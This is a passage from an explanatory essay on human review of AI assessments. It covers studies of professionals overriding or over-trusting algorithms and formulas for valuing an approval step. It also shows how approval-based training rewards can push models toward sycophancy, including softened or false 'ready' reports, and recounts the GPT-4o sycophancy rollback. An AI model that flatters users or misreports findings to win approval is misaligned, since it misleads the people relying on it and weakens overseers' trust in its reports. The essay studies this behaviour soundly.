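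Suppose a radiologist's own reading puts the chance of disease at 20% (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI's prediction taken alone would multiply the odds by six. If the AI has picked up something she missed entirely, the right answer is 60%. If it has only reacted to a shadow she has already considered, the right answer is still 20%. She would say about 32% in both cases, according to the fitted formula. An observer would call her stubborn in the first case and gullible in the second, although she did the same thing each time and had no motive for either mistake.

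Agarwal and colleagues also tested two explanations that involve motives. They offered some radiologists a chance to earn $120 for accuracy, which made no significant difference. They then tested whether fear of liability might make radiologists reluctant to rule out a disease. Radiologists with this fear would raise their estimates when the AI rated disease likely but never lower them when it rated disease unlikely. The radiologists in the experiment did lower their estimates, on average, when the AI rated disease very unlikely. This counts against liability as the explanation in the experiment, but nobody could sue over these old cases, and a radiologist diagnosing a current patient may be more cautious.

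### Physicians who kept trusting a wrong AI

Other doctors have made the opposite mistake. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time, decided whether to give each one a new drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, for both groups.

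In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | Drug that worked | Drug that did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
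| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Unseen outcomes help explain why the physicians did not learn. Following the labels produced evidence that seemed to confirm them. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, a typical physician would have seen about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients recover, compared with 14 of the 30 others, only because more of the first group received the drug. To discover the mistake, the physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

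The physicians made these mistaken approvals even though they had full authority to ignore the AI and nothing to gain by following it. The task was artificial, because they had only the label for each patient and were not told whether anyone had validated the AI. The radiologists had an X-ray to read for themselves, which may be why they gave the AI too little weight while these physicians gave it too much.

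### Recommendations as protection from blame

A recommendation can also change the consequences of a mistake for the person who makes it. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tested this in Kentucky, where judges could already see whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation that judges not require a cash payment for release if the risk was low or moderate. The method of calculating risk stayed the same, so a judge who cared only about the predictions had no reason to behave differently.

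Judges nevertheless became about 50% more likely to waive the payment for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the trend for high-risk ones. The policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which some had been ignoring, and this may explain part of the increase. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the predictions in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she estimates the effect of the recommendation itself at 30–40% for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Waivers also rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, even though any judge could already see that they were low-risk.

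Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation shares the blame if things go wrong. The court records cover judges' decisions but not their reasons, and some judges may have treated the recommendation as an instruction or followed it to save effort. A later abstract by Albright refers more broadly to a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a recommendation as both information and a default that the decision-maker is reluctant to depart from. For example, a judge may hesitate to release someone the algorithm rates as high-risk, even if she privately doubts the score.

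A simplified version shows how this would affect the manager. Suppose that delaying a ready project costs 1 unit and launching an unready one costs 2. Let p be the probability that her project is unready, k the extra blame if she launches against a "not ready" verdict and the project fails, and b the bonus she loses by delaying. (The bonus is an addition to McLaughlin and Spiess's idea.) She will delay if

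p × (2 + k) > (1 − p) × 1 + b

which is the same as p > (1 + b) / (3 + k). The table takes the blame to be worth 2 units and the bonus 1.

| What the manager stands to lose personally | She delays if the chance of "unready" is above |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% |
| Blame for ignoring the verdict | 20% |
| The bonus | 67% |
| Both | 40% |

If she knows that the AI is right 85% of the time, she should put the chance at 59% after a "not ready" verdict, as calculated earlier. With only the bonus at stake, she would refuse to sign. If she also faced blame, she would sign, though her opinion of the project would be the same. Blame can therefore cancel out self-interest, but it can also make a manager too cautious. A manager with no bonus who thought the chance was 25% would delay a project that she ought to launch.

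### Child-protection workers who used an algorithm well

Professionals with discretion sometimes make good use of an algorithm's help. In a trial covering 4,681 cases, Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly varied whether child-protection workers had an algorithm's support when deciding which families to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 29% when the algorithm was available. The benefits were greatest for disadvantaged groups, and Black children came under less surveillance.

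Grimon and Mills found that the workers looked more carefully at other information that the algorithm had drawn to their attention, so they did not achieve this just by obeying a score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports similarly encouraging results from a randomised study of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment.

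Unseen outcomes are less of a problem in these trials, because a child's injury can reach a hospital's records whether or not anyone investigated the family. The trials also do not contradict the bail study, because they compare people using an algorithm with people working without one, whereas Angelova and colleagues compared people using an algorithm with the algorithm alone. An agency's staff could make better decisions with a tool than without it, but still worse ones than the tool alone. The trials therefore support giving professionals an algorithm's advice, but they do not show that overriding it helped.

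### How much is left for self-interest

None of these studies varied what the professional stood to lose by accepting a recommendation, so they cannot measure how much self-interest contributes to overrides. They do show that much of an AI's benefit can be lost without it. On average, the radiologists gained nothing from a more accurate AI, even though they were reading old X-rays for which they would face no consequences. Misjudged probabilities explain the pattern of their mistakes well.

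Overconfidence probably contributes too. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Martin in which radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more from AI. Like misreading probabilities, overconfidence should lead to mistakes about both welcome and unwelcome recommendations. That fits the bail judges, who overrode the algorithm in both directions.

Blame is a better-supported explanation than overconfidence, but Albright's results suggest that concern about blame often makes people follow a recommendation, which would reduce overrides. It could increase overrides where following the recommendation exposes the professional to more blame than rejecting it, as when a judge is advised to release someone who might commit a violent crime.

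Self-interest is most plausible as an explanation for the hiring managers' overrides, because they had to work with the people they chose. But a manager who prefers an applicant can feel that they are predicting the applicant will do well. The same ambiguity arose in the European experiment where recruiters and bankers did not follow advice that would have earned them money.

Most of these professionals had less to lose than the manager does. A recommendation to detain a stranger or treat a patient doesn't usually cost the judge or doctor a bonus, so the studies could understate the effect of self-interest on reviewers with a personal stake. The direction of the overrides can hint at their cause. If managers in her company reverse "ready" and "not ready" verdicts at about the same rate, their employer should suspect poor judgement first. If they reverse only the "not ready" verdicts, the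 bonus becomes a more likely cause, though honest surprise at bad news could produce the same pattern.

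## Calculating what an approval step is worth

A mistaken rejection costs an employer the same whether the reviewer was protecting a bonus or misjudging the odds. An employer can therefore estimate what an approval step is worth without settling anyone's motives, as long as it knows how often reviewers accept accurate and inaccurate assessments. Compared with accepting everything the AI produces:

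value of approval = (errors caught × loss avoided per error) − (accurate assessments rejected × loss per mistaken rejection) − cost of review time

The formula assumes that rejecting a wrong assessment leads to the correct outcome. An employer should calculate the approval step's value separately for welcome and unwelcome assessments, because reviewers may accept the two at very different rates.

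### An invented example

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 assessments, 700 welcome to the reviewer and 300 unwelcome, and 90% of each group are accurate. These figures and the acceptance rates below are invented.

| Assessments | Number | Share accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome, accurate | 630 | 97% | 611 | 19 |
| Welcome, inaccurate | 70 | 80% | 56 | 14 |
| Unwelcome, accurate | 270 | 70% | 189 | 81 |
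| Unwelcome, inaccurate | 30 | 40% | 12 | 18 |

The reviewer catches 32 errors and rejects about 100 accurate assessments. Leaving aside the time it takes, her review is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than 3.1 times as much harm as a mistaken rejection. The threshold is about 1.4 times for welcome assessments and 4.5 times for unwelcome ones. But she catches 60% of the errors in unwelcome assessments and only 20% of those in welcome ones, so an employer who counted only the errors caught would think she reviewed unwelcome assessments better.

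These thresholds assume that a missed error does equal harm in both groups, which isn't true of the manager's project reviews. An unready project launches if she accepts a false "ready" or rejects a true "not ready". If the AI's verdicts all took effect, 70 unready projects would launch and 30 ready ones would wait. With her review, 137 unready projects launch and 31 ready ones wait. Both outcomes are worse, so her review can't be justified on accuracy, however the two losses are weighted. As with the decision to buy Hawk-Eye, the employer needs separate figures for each kind of mistake.

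The next table returns to equal losses in both groups and compares her with two other reviewers.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Accurate assessments rejected | Pays if a missed error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer in the example | 32 | 100 | 3.1 mistaken rejections |
| One who treats all assessments as she treats welcome ones | 20 | 27 | 1.35 mistaken rejections |
| One who accepts 97% of accurate assessments and catches 60% of errors in both groups | 60 | 27 | 0.45 mistaken rejections |

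Even-handedness alone accounts for the improvement from 3.1 to 1.35. The rest of the improvement comes from being better at telling accurate assessments from inaccurate ones. Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues apply to monitoring AI systems, separates this ability from a person's general readiness to raise an alarm. Removing a reviewer's bonus might make her less ready to reject bad news, but it would not make her better at spotting faulty assessments. Adding a second reviewer, a remedy discussed later, would change the acceptance rates but not the formula.

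### The cost of checking

Suppose a missed error costs $5,000, a mistaken rejection costs $1,000 and each review takes $50 of staff time. The reviewer in the example would save about $60,000 per 1,000 assessments before paying for review time, but only about $10,000 after. The most accurate reviewer in the table would still save about $223,000.

*The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, argues that the economic case for a tool depends on how much checking an output costs compared with producing it. Using a tool to extract figures from a document can be worth the cost even if someone checks every figure. For work that is mostly judgement, checking can cost nearly as much as deciding from scratch, so a tool is not worth the cost if every output needs full review.

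Some assessments also take longer to review than others. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) points out that advice can improve an expert's decision only when it contradicts her, and that experts take longer to deal with contradictory advice. The paper proposes AI advisers that stay silent when the likely improvement is worth less than the expert's time. In the manager's case, silence would leave the decision with her, so an employer would have to be sure that the AI withheld bad news because it wasn't worth her time, not because she tended to reject it.

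An employer can also limit review to the assessments most likely to be wrong. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for doing so:

review if q < 1 − r − c/L

Here q is the probability that the AI's output is correct, r is the probability that the result will still be wrong after review, c is the cost of a review and L is the loss from an error. The reviewer in the example leaves about 17% of results wrong, including the accurate assessments she rejects. If a review costs 1% of the loss from an error, the right-hand side is about 82%, so she should not review assessments that are 90% likely to be correct. The most accurate reviewer leaves 6.7% wrong, which raises the right-hand side to about 92%, so it is worth having her review those assessments. The rule treats all errors as equally costly, and r has to be estimated from cases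 like the ones under review.

### What a decision tells an outsider

Someone who sees only the reviewer's decision, such as a director or a regulator, can use the same figures to judge whether the assessment was accurate.

| Probability that the assessment is accurate | Welcome | Unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 90% | 90% |
| After she approves it | 92% | 94% |
| After she rejects it | 57% | 82% |

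When the reviewer rejects an unwelcome assessment, there is still an 82% chance that it was accurate. Her rejection of a welcome assessment deserves more attention, because she rarely rejects one without good reason.

Her approval, by contrast, is stronger evidence of accuracy when the assessment is unwelcome. She is 1.75 times as likely to approve an unwelcome assessment if it is accurate as if it is inaccurate (70% against 40%), but only 1.21 times as likely for a welcome one (97% against 80%). Neither kind of approval adds much when the AI is already right 90% of the time.

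The 82% depends heavily on how accurate the AI's unwelcome assessments are. If only 60% of them were accurate, the same acceptance rates would mean that 43% of those she rejected were accurate, so most of her rejections would be right. This could easily happen even with an AI that judges ready and unready projects equally well, because its "not ready" verdicts are less reliable when few projects are unready. The 85% accurate AI described earlier, for example, was right in only 59% of its "not ready" verdicts but 96% of its "ready" verdicts. An outsider therefore needs to know the accuracy of the unwelcome assessments in particular.

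The ratios of 1.75 and 1.21 depend only on the acceptance rates, not on the AI's accuracy. Her approval of bad news is informative because she rejects most of the unwelcome assessments that are wrong. If she accepted more than about 58% of those wrong assessments, her approval of bad news would be weaker evidence than her approval of good news. If she rejected 30% of unwelcome assessments whether or not they were accurate, an outsider would learn nothing from her approval of them.

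### Estimating the figures from real decisions

Few employers know these acceptance rates, because they rarely find out what would have happened if a reviewer had decided differently. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how much an organisation can learn by randomly choosing the cases in which reviewers see the AI's recommendation.

Suppose judges release some defendants and require cash bail from the rest, and they see an algorithm's recommendation in a random half of cases. Nobody knows how many defendants would offend if all were released without bail, but random selection makes the number about the same in each half. If ten fewer released defendants offend in the half with recommendations, the judges must have required bail from about ten more defendants who would have offended. The same reasoning applies to defendants who would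 have behaved well. The organisation can therefore compare both kinds of mistake with and without the AI, even though it can't count every mistake.

Comparing people with the AI alone is harder, because the AI would have released some defendants whom the judges did not. The method then gives a range instead of a single figure, and the range tends to be narrower when the judges and the AI agree more often. Ben-Michael and colleagues repeat the comparison with different relative weights for the two mistakes, so an organisation can see at which weights the data favour the person, favour the AI, or are inconclusive.

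They applied the method to interim data from 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge who saw the algorithm's recommendation still departed from it in about a quarter of cases, usually to be more lenient. Seeing the recommendation did not measurably improve the judge's decisions. But following it every time would have required cash bail from substantially more people who would have behaved well. When the outcome measured was new violent crime, the overall error rate would also have been significantly higher.

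This result appears to contradict what Angelova and colleagues found because the two studies treated strictness differently. Angelova and colleagues set aside differences in strictness, while Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with the unadjusted recommendations, which were harsher than the judge. An approval step may therefore be worth having because the AI's threshold is in the wrong place, even if the AI ranks cases better than the reviewer does. In that case, moving the threshold might be cheaper than having an approval step.

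### Predicting how an arrangement will perform

Requiring approval for everything is one way to divide work between people and an AI. The AI could also decide the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to people, with or without showing them its opinion. Testing every possibility would take many experiments. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose running one experiment and using it to predict the results of the others.

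The calculation starts with an AI that gives calibrated probabilities, so that 70% of the statements it rates 70% likely to be true are true. It also requires measuring V(x), the share of cases that people classify correctly when the AI gives a probability of x. If the AI decided those cases alone, it would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. People should decide the cases where V(x) is higher than that, and the AI should decide the others. The predicted accuracy of an arrangement is the average, over all cases, of the accuracy of whoever decides each one, given what people see.

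The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on its wording or on which other cases the AI is handling. The researchers tested it on fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia with help from GPT-4o, and earned more for correct answers. People did worse than the AI when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, and better in between. When it gave 50%, for example, they were right 62% of the time.

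In the second stage, new participants worked under five arrangements. The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People see the AI's exact probability and decide everything | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People see one of three probability levels and decide everything | 73.2% | 72.5% |
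| The AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest with its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The predictions were all within 1.6 percentage points. The largest error was for people working without the AI, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easy for people, which the method does not account for.

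The second row is closest to an approval step, and people in that arrangement were about a point less accurate than the AI alone. People improved accuracy only when the AI left them the cases it was unsure about, and showing them its probability for those cases made almost no difference.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy to overconfidence. Participants gave the AI's opinion roughly the right weight but put too much faith in their own. Correcting their overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 points for correcting their neglect of the AI. By contrast, the radiologists in the earlier experiment, which two of the same researchers worked on, gave the AI too little weight. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice.

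V(x) can also predict what will happen when the AI improves. GPT-5.6 Sol with web access would be right 86.4% of the time on its own. If people had the final say on every statement, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best arrangement would give people the final say on 13.9% of the statements and raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point over the AI alone. These predictions assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024. They may also understate the new model's accuracy, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked involved wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

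A theoretical paper, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion. If people treat an AI's information as new when it overlaps with their own, a sufficiently capable AI does better alone than with a person. When the overlap is severe, this happens as soon as the AI becomes more accurate than the person.

The fact-checkers had no reason to prefer "true" to "false". The researchers note that the statements were politically neutral and that participants shared the designer's goals, apart from the effort involved. When some assessments are unwelcome, an employer would need a separate V(x) for welcome and unwelcome ones. In the invented example, the AI is 90% likely to be right in both groups, but final decisions are right 89% of the time for welcome assessments and only 69% for unwelcome ones. An employer that measured only the combined figure of 83%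 would underestimate how much the reviewer reduces accuracy on unwelcome assessments and overestimate how much she reduces it on welcome ones.

### Do pairs beat the better partner?

Fact-checking is only one task, and results vary a good deal between tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported differences as g, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

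People with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The second result depended on which was better. The pair beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision, as at an approval step.

In two tasks from one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time. People identified 81% of bird photographs correctly alone and 90% with the AI. When identifying fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow the AI every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

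Most of these studies predate today's AI systems, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect. But an update by the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI and finds much the same pattern as the original. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with an AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers). AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work.

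Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, are more optimistic. They re-examined the papers in the 2024 analysis and found that participants learned the right answer after each case in only 10 of the 74. Human–AI pairs tended to do slightly better than the better partner alone in those studies (g = 0.12) and slightly worse in the others (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. No study randomly assigned which participants got feedback. Managers would get such feedback only on the projects they launched.

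For an employer with an accurate AI, the most relevant of these figures is −0.54, because it compares human-AI pairs with the AI working alone in cases where the AI was stronger than the human. But it is an average over very different tasks, and it doesn't account for some mistakes being more harmful than others. A pair that made more errors in total could still be preferable if it avoided the most harmful ones.

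An approval step is worth far more when the AI is often wrong. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a system that Michigan used to accuse people of unemployment fraud. A later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no person had reviewed them, compared with 44% when someone had. If 93% of accusations are false, a reviewer who catches 60% of the false ones and rejects 30% of the true ones would stop 558 false accusations and 21 true ones out of every 1,000 accusations reviewed.

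### Reasons for approval other than accuracy

A reasonable objection to all these calculations is that organisations also require approval for reasons other than accuracy. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for a person in an automated process, only one of which is correcting errors. A person can also give reasons for a decision, take responsibility for it, slow the process down, treat those affected with respect or stop the system in an emergency. Regulators may want some of these even if they make decisions less accurate.

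Legitimacy is a real benefit if the people affected care who decided. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more an AI was involved. But a reviewer who does not understand why the AI reached its verdict can only invent a justification afterwards. If she also has a stake in the outcome, an applicant she rejects may have more reason to complain than one the AI rejects.

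Accountability has a similar weakness. A signature identifies someone to question when things go wrong, which may make that person more careful. But it can also expose her to blame for a system she had no real power to correct. Crootof and colleagues cite the researcher Ben Green's argument that requiring human oversight often legitimises governments' use of faulty algorithms without fixing them.

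Legitimacy and accountability are hard to price, but an organisation can use the formula to calculate what it is paying for them. If a missed error costs $2,000 and a mistaken rejection costs $1,000, the reviewer in the invented example costs her employer about $36 per assessment, before time costs. The employer can then decide whether having her approval is worth that much.

The argument from rare disasters is easier to put into numbers. Suppose one assessment in 100,000 would cause a disaster if it took effect, and the reviewer would stop half of those. Preventing them would make up for the $36 if each disaster cost more than about $7 million. A disaster plainly could cost that much in some systems, such as those that control aircraft or power stations. But if the AI wrongly reports good news and the reviewer catches only 20% of such errors, as in the example, each disaster would have to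 cost about $18 million.

The reviewer might also cause disasters. Accepting every AI assessment would prevent the disasters that the AI correctly warns of, but she rejects 30% of accurate bad news. If the AI gives correct warnings at least as often as false reassurance, she will let through more disasters than she stops. An employer can avoid this by letting her halt launches that the AI has approved, but not overrule its warnings.

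## What approvals teach the system being approved

The formula in the previous section treats the AI's accuracy as fixed. But companies also use people's approvals to train AI systems or to decide which version to keep. Rejecting an accurate warning can therefore make an AI less likely to give similar warnings, including to people who would have acted on them.

The manager's refusal to sign has this effect only if someone acts on it, for example by sending reviewers' decisions to the AI's developer or rewriting the AI's instructions after complaints.

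### How ratings change a model

A developer first trains a language model to predict large amounts of text, and then to imitate good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Training from human preferences usually comes next. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same request and say which they prefer. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score, and the usual formula turns scores into predictions:

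P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Two answers with equal rewards should each win half the time, and an answer whose reward is one point higher should win 73% of the time. The reward model can score answers that nobody has rated.

Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores. With no limit, this could turn it into a machine for producing whatever the reward model happens to overrate. The developer therefore also penalises drift, meaning how far the model's answers have moved from what it would originally have produced:

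objective = average reward − drift penalty × distance from the original model

The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward / drift penalty), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Accuracy affects these new probabilities only if it affects the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this solution to work out when training makes a model more sycophantic.

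### Plain and softened reports

Suppose the AI can describe an unready project in two ways. The plain report says that the project is not ready because the migration script drops customer records. The softened report says that the project is nearly ready and suggests another look at the script. The AI starts out equally likely to write either. Reviewers approve 70% of plain reports and 85% of softened ones, and the developer uses the approval rate as the reward, with a drift penalty of 0.05. After training, the odds are

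softened : plain = e^(0.85/0.05) : e^(0.70/0.05) = e^17 : e^14 ≈ 20 : 1

The softened report's share rises from 50% to about 95%, so the plain report almost disappears, while average approval rises only from 77.5% to about 84%. Smaller gaps in approval also have an effect, as the next table shows.

| Softened report's lead in approval | Its share after training, drift penalty 0.05 | Its share after training, drift penalty 0.20 |
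|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 60% | 52% |
| 5 points | 73% | 56% |
| 10 points | 88% | 62% |
| 15 points | 95% | 68% |

A higher drift penalty reduces the shift but also limits anything useful the AI could learn from the ratings. The result also depends on how often the AI softened its reports before training. If it softened only 1% of them, training would raise the share to about 17%. If it never softened any, training under this formula could not introduce softened reports.

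Selection can have the same effect without any training. If the AI writes four drafts and the software keeps the one with the highest predicted approval, it will keep a softened one about 94% of the time.

This can happen even when reviewers aren't protecting themselves, because a manager's decision has the same effect on training whether it comes from honest doubt or concern for a bonus.

The reviewer in the previous section's example would encourage false assessments as well as softer wording. She accepted 70% of accurate bad news but 80% of inaccurate good news, so when a project isn't ready, falsely reporting "ready" would earn the AI more reward than correctly reporting "not ready". The table applies the formula to her decisions, with a drift penalty of 0.05.

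| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unready projects that the AI calls "ready" | 21% | 66% |
| Ready projects that the AI calls "not ready" | 5% | almost 0% |
| Accurate assessments | 90% | 78% |
| Assessments she approves | 87% | 90% |

These figures assume that the reward model predicts her decisions perfectly and that the AI starts with the same chance of error on every unready project. Her employer would see approvals go up and might conclude that the AI had improved.

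### Agreement in human ratings

Evidence that real ratings favour agreement goes back at least to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The paper analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a set of human comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had used in training. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices.

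Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers. As the researchers selected answers more strongly for high scores from the reward model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

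The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One of several changes in the update was an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

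Users' approval then misled OpenAI again. In small trials before the release, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the favourable trials. A trial that measures whether users like a model is unlikely to catch a fault caused by training on users' approval.

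OpenAI's account is an early assessment of several changes made together, so it doesn't show how much of the problem the ratings caused. The company also points out that a thumbs-down usually means something did go wrong. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users eventually discover that a flattering answer was wrong, though many users never find out.

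### Whether preference training is the main cause

Sycophancy persisted after the withdrawal. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 measurement in which models from seven families agreed with a user's stated wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

Researchers now disagree about how much sycophancy comes from preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. The table shows their sycophancy immediately before and after preference training.

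| | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up a correct answer when the user objected | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Sided with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Protected the user's self-image when giving advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Across all nine, the average increase was only about 0.3 points. Most of the sycophancy was already there after supervised fine-tuning. The largest later increase, 11.7 points in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, came from a stage that rewards answers a program can check, so users' approval doesn't obviously explain it.

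These results don't fully rule out human ratings as a cause. Larger models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the material for supervised fine-tuning, so ratings could have influenced the small models indirectly. Yang and colleagues could not check this.

Preference training can also pass on sycophancy that is hard to notice in the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training a student model on pairs of answers from two teacher models. The student became more sycophantic when the teacher that wrote the preferred answers was more sycophantic than the other teacher. An audit of one training set found no overt examples of sycophantic agreement. Training on the preferred answers alone had much less effect.

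Shapira and colleagues ran experiments that help explain why the results vary. They took factual questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, and produced 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Training on preferences can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on what the raters rewarded.

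In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one in three sets of human comparisons. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data; 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on chatbots' answers; and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries.

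Much of the preference for agreement was reasonable because it occurred when the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one.

This may be because Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings encourage more sycophancy when the person who wrote a request also rates the answer, because someone with a mistaken belief tends to prefer answers that agree with it. They have not tested this, and the two sets of comparisons differ in many other ways. If the conjecture is right, approval steps are a poor source of training data, because the manager is judging a report on her own project. She also has a bonus at stake, unlike most people who rate chatbots.

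### Changing the reward

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the AI agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing such agreement. In the invented example, the penalty for softening would be 0.15, equal to the softened report's lead in approval, and the two reports would stay at 50% each. The penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy but doesn't remove what was already there. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when an answer endorses a belief only through emphasis.

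Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative raters and checking that the data include enough cases where the right answer is to disagree. Yang and colleagues would start before preference training, with the texts and model answers that developers choose. But removing flattering examples may not be enough at any stage if neutral-looking comparisons can also pass on sycophancy.

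Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using an AI judge whose grading instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. That model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one whose judge's instructions played those values down.

### Subordinates who report what the boss believes

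Economists have studied a similar problem among employees. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models a firm that cannot check whether a subordinate's report is true, so it compares the report with the superior's opinion and pays the subordinate more when the two are close.

Suppose an engineer earns more when his estimate is close to his manager's conclusion, and his evidence suggests that moving the customer records will take 30 days. If he has no idea what she thinks, 30 is also his best guess at what she will conclude, so he has no reason to change it. If he hears that she expects about 10, he will earn more by giving a lower figure. Stronger rewards make subordinates work harder to find things out but less honest about what they find. Prendergast shows that a firm may therefore do better without any incentive pay.

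The superior in this model needs only an opinion that affects the subordinate's pay, and need not have a bonus or pride at stake. The comparison with AI holds when people's opinions determine the reward and the AI has some clue to those opinions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of such clues across 14 models and found that putting a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

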